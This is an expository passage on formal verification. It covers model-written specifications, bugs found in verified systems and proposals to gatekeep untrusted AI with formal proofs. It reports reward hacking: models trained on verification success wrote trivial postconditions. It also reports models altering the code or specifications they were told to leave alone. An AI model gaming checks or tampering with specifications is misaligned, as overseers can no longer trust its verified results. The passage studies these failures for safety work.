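Let $e$ be the share of translations that are unfaithful, $a$ the chance that the judge accepts an unfaithful one, and $r$ the chance that it rejects a faithful one. If the judge sees one candidate per statement, then

$$P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-r)}, \qquad P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a) + (1-e)r}.$$

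With $a$ and $r$ both at 10%, this gives:

| Unfaithful before judging | Unfaithful among accepted | Unfaithful among rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.5% | 79% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 8% |

A judge's approval most reduces the chance that a translation is wrong when the translator errs often and the judge rarely misses an error. A judge with GPT-4o's error rates from the *CriticLean* test would lower that chance only from 30% to 21% by approving a translation.

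When a translator is very good, most of the judge's rejections are false alarms. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of GPT-5.2's judgments of translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only 4 of the 54 rejections were classified as translation errors. It is safer to test the judge's stated objection in Lean before changing the statement, since a mistaken correction could introduce an error.

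Anyone relying on an approval should also find out how many candidates the judge evaluated. If a system resampled until the judge approved, a person or a different model should check the selected statement once, and a failure should not trigger more sampling. A model from a different family is preferable, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the first judge.

Users can estimate $a$ for their own subject by taking statements known to be faithful, introducing errors such as a dropped hypothesis or a change from integers to natural numbers, and counting how many of the altered versions the judge accepts. It is sensible to require back-translations to state the type of every variable and the value of every operation in its edge cases, so that "minus" comes with a note about what happens when the difference would be negative.

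## Program specifications written by language models

A language model can now take a description in ordinary language and write a program, a specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. The verifier checks only that proof, so a model can pass by writing a specification that requires very little. The weak specifications in Tan's training experiment came with the tasks, but a model that writes its own specification can introduce the weakness itself.

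Misu and colleagues give an example in Java. The method `changeCase` swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. Given the finished method, a language model wrote this specification:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z')
    ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the `ensures` clause is the postcondition, and `\result` is the character that the method returns. The method verifies, but the postcondition is too weak. It allows any capital letter as the result for a lowercase letter, not just the matching one, and any result at all for other characters, so a method that always returned Q would verify too. The precondition is also too strict. It excludes characters such as + and ~, which the method handles correctly, so the specification guarantees nothing about them.

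### How often verified specifications say too little

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 verified specifications of Java methods, about 95% of them written by language models and the rest by two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in another 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. The researchers tested the specifications on correct results and on altered, wrong ones. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct results and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

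Several of those models date from 2024, but the gap persists with newer ones. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, produced verified specifications for 74% of a sample of 120 methods, and specifications that were adequate by the same standard for 25%.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) proves that a specification is weak by finding a second program that also satisfies it but returns a different result on some valid input. One example computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`, like the one in the cowbell task. Both programs verify, but for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the second returns 0.

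A benchmark had labelled 359 model-written specifications of this kind "strong", and 252 of them (70%) turned out to be weak. The label meant only that a model had written the specification when asked for a strong one. People did better in another collection, but 19 of the roughly 185 specifications they had labelled strong were weak too. (Some tasks have several right answers, and a specification that allows them all is not at fault.)

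Training can make the problem worse. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for Dafny programs. When the reward depended only on valid syntax and verification, the models learned to write postconditions such as `500 <= 5000`. The largest model's specifications verified 92.6% of the time, but only 37.3% were at least as strong as a reference specification. An extra reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference raised that share to 55.3% but lowered the verification rate to 85.9%.

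The researchers also examined 115 failures of a smaller model that had received the extra reward. They classed 60 specifications as too weak, 51 as unverifiable and only 4 as trivial. The low count of trivial specifications may not carry over to models trained without that reward. But a filter for empty or trivial postconditions probably won't solve the problem, because most of the weak specifications looked reasonable but left something out.

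### Specifications that copy the program's mistake

People usually verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct. For *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore collected both correct and incorrect C programs, 500 and 903 respectively, that people had written for programming contests. Three models wrote a specification for each program from its code and contest description, without being told whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make an incorrect program fail verification.

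| Model | Incorrect programs that verified (of 903) | Specification copied the mistake | Specification too weak | Correct programs that verified (of 500) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 | 36 | 33 | 78 |

In 111 of the 185 false acceptances, the specification copied the faulty program's behavior instead of describing what the contest required. GPT-5.5 had the fewest false acceptances, but 82% of them involved copied specifications. Software sorted the cases into "copied" and "weak", and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers. But in the samples that people sorted by hand, copied specifications also outnumbered weak ones for every model.

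More incorrect programs than correct ones passed verification against GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, partly because the collection contains nearly twice as many incorrect programs. With equal numbers of each, about 39% of the verified programs would have been incorrect for GPT-5.4-mini, 33% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 13% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 screened programs more reliably by reasoning about them in ordinary language than through formal verification. Wang and colleagues had it reason this way about 557 of the programs and then say whether each met its description. It approved 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, about 7% of those approved would have been wrong, roughly half the rate for verified programs. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current systems may well do better at both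 tasks.

One contest problem shows how copying happens. A diamond starts as a single cell and grows at each step by adding every neighbouring cell, and the program must return the number of cells at size $n$. The correct program returns $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote the postcondition that the result equals $2n(n-1)+1$. This verifies immediately because it repeats the program's only line. If the program had incorrectly returned $2n(n-1)+2$, a postcondition copied the same way would have verified just as easily.

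When GPT-5.5 also saw the description, it defined the number of cells step by step:

$$r(1) = 1, \qquad r(n) = r(n-1) + 4(n-1)$$

This definition doesn't depend on the program, and adding up the steps gives

$$r(n) = 1 + 4\,(1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1)) = 2n(n-1) + 1.$$

But the verifier couldn't carry out the induction, so the better specification failed.

Across the 500 correct programs, specifications written from the code alone verified 22.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% when the models also saw the program's description and 9.3% when they saw the description and only the function's signature. Choosing a method by its verification rate would therefore favor the one that gives the model no description of what the program is for.

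Repeated repair carries a similar risk. Wang and colleagues tried a workflow that included up to three rounds of revision based on the verifier's messages. On incorrect programs, the workflow raised the share of faithful specifications from 25.0% to 29.5% across the three models, but GPT-5.5's share peaked after the first round and then fell.

### Specifications written before the program

LeetProof, the system described in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, settles the specification before a model writes the program. A model writes the specification from the task description along with about ten test cases, and a model judge reviews it. The system also uses random testing to search for wrong outputs that the specification accepts.

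The researchers compared LeetProof's specifications with human-written ones for 188 problems from VERINA, a Lean benchmark. A prover showed that 150 were equivalent, and people examined the rest:

- In 16 cases, the benchmark's own specification was at fault.
- In 14, the preconditions differed harmlessly.
- In 3, the description was ambiguous.
- In 2, the specification was stricter than the task required.
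- In 3, it was wrong.

The paper counts the equivalent specifications and the first three groups on this list as correct or defensible. It gives their total as 169, but they add up to 183, and 183 matches the reported accuracy of 97.4%. The paper's total seems to omit the 14 harmless differences.

Seven faulty specifications got past the model judge, and random testing caught two of them. The three wrong ones that remained were too restrictive in edge cases that the tests never included. This is not surprising, since the same model wrote both the specifications and the tests.

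Random testing also exposed faults in published benchmarks. With some help from the prover, it found 16 faulty entries among the 189 in VERINA, and on its own it found 18 among the 161 in CLEVER, another Lean benchmark. In 28 of these 34 entries, the postcondition was too weak. Testing took nine minutes to find 13 of the VERINA faults, while checking equivalence with the prover took about eight hours.

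LeetProof's accuracy is far higher than the one-in-four rate that Wang and colleagues report for incorrect programs, but the difference can't all be due to writing the specification first. The problems, models and languages also differed, and nobody gave LeetProof a faulty program that could mislead it.

### What each measure of quality rewards

| Measure | Specifications that score well |
| --- | --- |
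| Verification success | Those that say little or repeat the code |
| Agreement with a reference | Those that match the reference, including its mistakes |
| Rejection of mutated programs | Those that describe exactly what the given program does, right or wrong |

Houdini, one of the older tools in the Java study, shows that a high verification rate can be misleading. It fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes. On one benchmark it had the highest verification rate, 94%, but it produced adequate specifications for only 2% of the methods. Of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, 91% held vacuously because the precondition excluded every valid input.

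Faulty references can distort scores here, as they can in ProofNet. Yan and colleagues' example of a weak specification concerns weather data. The reference precondition requires every value in the record to be at least −273.15, which makes sense for temperatures but also allows a humidity of −5. The model's precondition requires humidity to be at least 0, so it excludes inputs that the reference allows, which is enough to make it fail the comparison.

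Comparison with a reference also depends on the prover's strength, as it does for theorems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that dependence in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They had a model prove that each specification accepts the right outputs on individual test cases, and also looked for wrong outputs that it accepts. The best model's specifications passed on 28% of the problems. But when the same prover tried specifications that experts had written and reviewed, it could prove all the right outputs for only 30%, so the 28% mostly reflects the prover's limits.

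The third measure makes small changes to the program and counts how many changed versions fail verification. For `changeCase`, the inadequate specification above rejected 36% of 33 changed programs, an empty one rejected 9%, and an exact one rejected 94%. These rates rank the three specifications correctly, but the empty one should have rejected nothing. Its rejections came from proofs that failed for unrelated reasons. In a sample that Misu and colleagues examined, only 27% of the rejections came from a postcondition that ruled out the changed behavior.

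Mutation also can't expose a mistake that the specification copies from the program. If the diamond program wrongly returned $2n(n-1)+2$ and the postcondition repeated that formula, the specification would reject every change that affected the result and could get a perfect score. It would also count as strong under the test that Silva and colleagues use, because it permits exactly one output for each input.

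### Who should write the specification

The safest practice is to have a person or model write the precondition and postcondition from the requirement, without seeing the program or being rewarded when it verifies. The writer needs the function's name and types, and examples whose answers someone has worked out from the requirement. Another model can then read the code and write the loop invariants and other hints that the proof needs, but should not be allowed to change the precondition or postcondition.

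Models that saw only a signature also had to write proof hints for loops they couldn't see, so their 9.3% verification rate is not good evidence against writing specifications before seeing the code. But no published experiment seems to have tested this practice strictly. Wang and colleagues came closest, with a prompt that had the model first work out the precondition and postcondition from the description. On incorrect programs, this raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. However, the model then saw the code before writing the final specification, and was free to revise those conditions.

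Telling a model to leave the specification alone does not guarantee that it will. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models C functions with their intended behavior and asked them to add whatever the verifier needed. The models changed the behavior stated in the preconditions and postconditions about 8% of the time. Software should compare the final specification with the original, as the comparator tool does for Lean theorems.

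Feedback from tests helps a language model write better specifications if the expected answers are independent of the program being specified. When Codex could see how its specifications scored on test cases, the share of methods with adequate specifications rose from 25% to 41% in the sample of 120, and from 60% to 75% on another benchmark. The expected answers came from programs known to be correct. Answers from a faulty program would have steered Codex toward specifications that permit the fault.

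When verification fails, someone who knows the requirement should decide whether the program or the specification is wrong. That person should also read the precondition and postcondition when verification succeeds. For the ladder program, this would take seconds, because the postcondition's only constraint on the number of rungs is that it isn't negative.

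## What the specifications of verified software left out

A one-line postcondition about a ladder is quick to check. Verified compilers, operating systems and network services have much longer specifications, and they depend on hardware and other software that nobody has verified. In such projects, an error can survive a correct proof in three places:

- the specification, if it omits or misstates something people wanted
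- the assumptions about the environment, such as how a network or processor behaves
- unverified code around the verified core

### An early warning

In 1969, Peter Naur described a program for breaking text into lines. It had to break lines only at blanks or existing line breaks, fit as many words as possible on each line, and keep every line within a fixed width. According to the 2016 blog post *On formalism in specifications*, Naur published the program with a proof that it met these requirements. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) listed several faults in the program.

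A single test run would have exposed two of the faults. The program stored each word until it read the next blank or line break, then wrote a separator followed by the word. As a result, it usually began the first line with an unwanted blank, and it omitted the last word if no blank or line break followed it. Given the text "the cat", the program wrote " the".

Naur's proof was informal, and a machine-checked one might have caught these mistakes. But the requirements also had gaps that no proof checker could fill, such as what to do with two blanks in a row or a word too long for any line. Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a longer description to close such gaps, which Bertrand Meyer later criticized for ambiguities and contradictions. They also published a correction to three lines of their own printed program, though another copy in the same paper was correct.

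### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each, several servers hold copies of the same data. The hard part is the protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or servers crash. A "shim layer" of ordinary, unverified code connects the verified code to the network and the disk.

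The researchers read the source code, specifications and documentation, and wrote down guesses about what might be missing or wrong. They tested these guesses with debuggers and with a fuzzer, a program that creates unusual conditions at random. Theirs duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs known from unverified systems. The search took more than eight months and found 16 bugs:

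| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program could never fail |
| Shim layer: communication | 5 | A line break inside a request let a client run extra commands |
| Shim layer: disk | 3 | A server discarded its old backup before the new one was safely stored |
| Shim layer: resource limits | 3 | A message was too large for the receiving server's buffer |
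| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. The developers confirmed the problems but disputed whether one was a bug.

The disputed case concerns IronFleet's specification, which did not require the server to recognize repeated requests. A server must do this because a client that gets no answer sends its request again. IronFleet's server did recognize repeats, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn the feature off. They also proved that, under the specification, a single request to a counter could leave the counter at any value.

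IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the omission and that applications could filter out repeated requests. They had promised linearizability, which roughly means that the copies behave like one server handling one request at a time. In their view, that does not include carrying out each request only once, and they added a comment to the code to explain this. The released program was correct, but a later programming mistake could have broken it without making verification fail.

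The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's example clients. A user who sees a post announcing a new photo should also be able to see the photo. When the post read "Uploaded", the client checked that the post, rather than the photo, was not empty. A post that reads "Uploaded" is never empty, so the check passed whether or not the photo had arrived.

One of Chapar's assumptions also failed in practice. Its algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose one user changes an entry from "NA" to "Request" and another user posts a reply. If a duplicate of the original "NA" message then arrives, the server applies it again, and a third user sees the reply but not the request. Chapar's developers answered that their guarantee holds whenever the network has the properties they had stated. That is correct, but the deployed system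 did not meet this condition. One could also classify this as a fault in the unverified shim layer, which could have detected duplicates and resent lost messages.

Even code generated from verified code could fail. One Verdi function called itself once for each entry that a slow server had missed. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not model the function's memory use.

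The three bugs in verification tools lay outside the part that reasons about proofs, unlike the Lean kernel bug. (The study mentions four tool bugs in one place but lists three.) IronFleet's prover crashed because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting the crash and accepted any program, including one that asserted "false".

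Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, at least one in each system. The researchers suggest that verification helps because a verified component can fail only if both the program and its specification or verifier have matching bugs. That protection is much weaker when a language model derives the specification from the program.

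The figures of 16 and 555 don't show which group is more reliable overall. Most of the unverified systems are much larger and have many more features and users, and their bugs were counted differently. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods for the same cost. The study did not measure cost, so it doesn't show whether eight months of testing and review would have removed the protocol bugs as effectively as a proof.

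Extra testing is worthwhile at the interfaces that contained the bugs, which typically amounted to a few hundred lines of code. The researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. One tool disables pieces of the program at random and reruns the verifier. It rediscovered that IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function.

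### Unverified code around a verified core

Researchers had already found a similar pattern in CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its verified stages preserve the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with only one correct interpretation. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

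Majority voting is risky if different programs make the same mistakes, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs involve the compiler's internal representation of a program, which differs greatly between compilers.

Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler, including CompCert, had silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program. CompCert's first failure was on this function:

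```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, so the comparison with −1 is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, apparently because it compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, an early stage of the compiler that the proof did not cover.

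Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction stores an offset in 16 bits, which allows values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected such values, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

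Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified "middle end", the stages that optimize the program, though every other compiler they tested had bugs there. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of C's number conversions. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time spent on the search. Csmith's programs did not use floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so this result is no evidence about how CompCert handles those.

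Fifteen years later, lean-zip had bugs in similar places. It is a compression library written in Lean, which the Lean developer Kim Morrison built in about two months with roughly 660 sessions of Claude Code, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of its main theorems is that for any data $x$ smaller than one gibibyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x.$$

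The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers on the library for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million executions. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they led to two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

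One bug in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. If a tiny file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard `unzip` program checks the listed size first.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on while they run. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $n + 24$. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers starts again from 0 at $2^{64}$, so for the largest possible $n$ it reserved

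$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 - 2^{64} = 23 \text{ bytes}$$

and could then write far more than 23 bytes into that space. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Unlike a kernel bug, it did not make the checker accept false theorems, but it meant that a compiled program could misbehave despite a valid proof.

The theorem above is also weak on its own. If both functions returned their input unchanged, they would satisfy it without saving any space. It covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, while most ZIP files that people receive come from other software. The project has further proofs about the compression format, which matter to anyone relying on lean-zip to read other people's files.

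### A Wi-Fi standard with two security proofs

WPA2, a security standard for Wi-Fi, has two main parts. In the "handshake", a device and an access point agree on a fresh secret key. An encryption protocol then uses the key to protect their messages. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) notes that researchers had proved both parts secure and that, apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack in over a decade. The paper then shows that someone within range could use an attack called KRACK to decrypt messages without learning the key.

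The handshake proof established, among other things, that the key stays secret. For every device $d$ and key $k$,

$$\text{Installed}(d,k) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{AttackerKnows}(k).$$

The encryption protocol needs something more. It numbers the messages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and must never use the same number twice with the same key. The key and the number together determine a string of bits $s$, which the protocol combines with a message $m$ to give the encrypted message $c = m \oplus s$. ($\oplus$ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ.) If a second message $m'$ has the same number, it uses the same $s$, so

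$$c \oplus c' = (m \oplus s) \oplus (m' \oplus s) = m \oplus m'.$$

An attacker who knows or can guess one message can then work out the other.

Neither proof covered what happens when a device installs a key. Installing a key sets the message number to 0. If the access point gets no reply to the third message of the handshake, it sends that message again. Under the standard, a device that receives the message twice installs the same key twice, so the numbering restarts and new messages reuse old numbers. An attacker can cause this by blocking the device's reply, but ordinary radio interference can also cause it.

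KRACK did not contradict either proof. The key was still secret, and the encryption was still secure as long as no number repeated. The handshake's specification left out the requirement that a device install each key only once. The handshake is part of the encryption protocol's environment, and an assumption about that environment was false. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green likewise describes the handshake and the encryption as separate mechanisms. The flaw was in the standard, so a device could be vulnerable because its programmers had followed it correctly.

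The standard was hard to repair without a better model. Vanhoef and Piessens supported their proposed fixes with only informal arguments, and the standards body adopted a slightly different fix. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first formal model detailed enough to represent KRACK in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). Many models treat encryption as unbreakable, but theirs lets an attacker exploit repeated numbers. It also includes features that seem unrelated to security, such as a power-saving mode that some versions of the attack use.

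When Cremers and colleagues left out the fixes, their model exhibited the known attacks. They proved that the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides once certain later fixes are included. The first result makes the second more convincing because it shows that the model can reveal real flaws, just as a sorting specification should be shown to reject some badly sorted lists before anyone trusts it. The proof covers only the design, so a device that implements it may still have programming mistakes.

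### Publishing the assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code, and on some processors its compiled binary, behaves as specified. They also publish a list of what those proofs take for granted. These are some of the main items in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
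| --- | --- |
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | A mistake in code that switches between the kernel and other programs |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
| The hardware behaves like the model | A faulty chip, or a processor running outside its temperature range |
| No device misuses direct access to memory | A faulty driver makes a network card overwrite the kernel |
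| The model includes every way information can leak | A program infers a secret from how long an operation takes |

The last assumption applies only to the proof that secrets do not leak, and the developers say it is false. That proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not leaks through timing. For virtual memory, the machine-checked proof depends on a list of conditions that people drew up, and the developers write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

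Such a list reduces the work of reviewing a system. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) quotes a 2009 explanation by Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves reviewers to examine the rest. The list has changed over time. In 2009, the proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but on supported processors separate tools now check the compiler's output. An older list from Trustworthy Systems includes about 600 lines of assembly code. A buyer therefore needs the list for the exact version and processor in the product.

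Publishing assumptions doesn't ensure that people read or understand them. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project's FAQ explains why the proofs don't guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures.

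A list of assumptions can also omit one that nobody thought to question. Formal models usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In "row-hammer" attacks, intensive access to some cells changes the contents of others nearby. Murray and van Oorschot point out that such an attack does not invalidate the proof about the model but still threatens the real machine.

Sometimes a proof can replace an assumption. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to statistics, and the mathematics often uses exact real numbers. Computers usually approximate these with floating-point numbers, and Ilya Mironov showed that an attacker could exploit the difference. A talk published by Lean (2026) describes SampCert, a verified noise generator that Amazon uses in one of its cloud services. Its proofs cover the sampling algorithms that the software runs. According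 to the talk, the custom program that converts the Lean code into the deployed version must still be trusted.

### Questions to ask about a verified product

| Question | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Does the proof cover the running code or only a design? | A correct protocol can have a faulty implementation |
| Which properties did the developers prove, and what would a user expect beyond them? | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to repeat a request |
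| Which code is outside the proof, and how have people tested it? | CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, and lean-zip crashed in its archive reader |
| What does the proof assume about the environment, and does this installation meet those conditions? | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used an unreliable one |
| If several parts have separate proofs, does each part guarantee what the others assume? | WPA2's handshake let message numbers repeat |
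| Does verification fail when someone deliberately breaks the program? | IronFleet still passed after researchers disabled its protection against repeats |

The first question is easy to overlook because developers may call a product "formally verified" when they have checked only its design. Many programmers start from the formal specification of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in software based on Raft and attributes them to the difficulty of turning a specification into working code. Antithesis sells testing tools, so it has an interest in finding such bugs, but it also considers a formal specification a great starting point and expects implementations written without one to have far more bugs.

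A buyer with the source code can answer the last question by adding an obviously false claim to it, such as 1 = 2, and running the supplier's verification process. If the process still reports success, the supplier's original "verified" result is not yet evidence that the software meets its specification. IronFleet's build tool would have failed this test on any machine where the prover crashed.

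## When a formal check is enough to permit strong optimization

The proofs for seL4 and CompCert cover software whose developers were trying to write it well. Some AI safety researchers want to rely on the same kind of proof when the developer is a powerful AI system that nobody trusts. The AI may use any search method, but people use its output only if the output passes a formal check. Because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it, people don't have to determine whether the AI is honest.

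### Three versions of the proposal

The strictest version is the provability oracle, a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People choose a theorem in advance, and an isolated AI searches for a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A verifier reads the proof and reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. Someone then destroys the verifier, so the outside world learns only that one digit. The device might well be safe, but it would do little to protect anyone from other AI systems, because the hard part of AI safety research is usually deciding which theorem to prove. Letting the AI suggest theorems would make the device more useful, but would also let the AI influence the design of later systems.

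In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying the idea to all technological infrastructure. Computer chips would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers would require a proof before acting. AI would write the programs and proofs. Humans would still control the specifications, with help from AI, and the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code.

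"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases its title claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. The paper argues that if a safety property has no proof, it must be possible to violate it, and a powerful AI may find a way to do so. This argument is reasonable for a formal property of a fully described machine, but it does not show that the property covers what people mean by "safe".

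The most developed version comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes what may happen after each action. It can give a range of probabilities where nobody knows the exact one.
- A *safety specification* $\psi$ assigns a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1 to each policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, in each world model $m$. The number could be the probability of a collision, for example.
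- A *verifier* calculates or bounds that number, and people deploy the policy only if the result is in a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a policy be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. This doesn't help if the first policy that passes is already bad.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to test this approach with a £59 million programme under Dalrymple. In early 2024, it originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

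The programme has since changed direction. In late 2025, it dropped an £18 million plan for specialized machine learning. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive soon anyway. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also cancelled the second funding round for applications that combine software with physical processes. One reason was that the programme had depended on the most dangerous models not being openly available, since a gatekeeper gives little protection if anyone can use an equally powerful model without one.

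Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds tools for AI-assisted verification, applying them first to cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

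ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that gatekeepers fail. But the programme will probably produce less evidence about physical systems than planned. The thesis also acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

### Can anyone specify harm?

If the formal check is the only limit on the search, nothing protects people from whatever the specification leaves out, and a strong search is likely to find such gaps. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it. Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather that time were spent studying the threats directly.

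Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the Perseverance rover to illustrate the gap between verified software and a successful mission. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in software that helped land the rover on Mars. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. By that estimate, even a perfect proof about the software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

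DNA synthesis is the most detailed point of dispute. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to release a biochemical design only if it is provably safe for humans. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating all of the body's roughly 36 trillion cells over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers that a guarantee needs much less precision. To show that a virus can't infect humans, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but a specification that is too strong can still be safe.

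This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, but it replaces "harmless" with "cannot enter human cells". A virus that destroys crops would pass. A sequence that someone inserts into human cells by gene editing, one of Dickson's examples, might also pass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an even narrower guarantee, that a synthesizer provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Engineers could plausibly verify a machine that compares each order with a list, but a newly designed pathogen would not be on the list.

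Dalrymple and colleagues offer a trial definition of harm, in which an action causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a power shortage forces a grid controller to disconnect one of two districts, and someone has rated the outcomes from 0 to 1. Disconnecting district A, which has a hospital, scores 0.6, and disconnecting district B scores 0.7.

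| Default level | Other options in the model | Disconnecting A | Disconnecting B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | none | harm | no harm |
| 0.5 | none | no harm | no harm |
| 0.8 | ask factories to use less power (0.9) | harm | harm |

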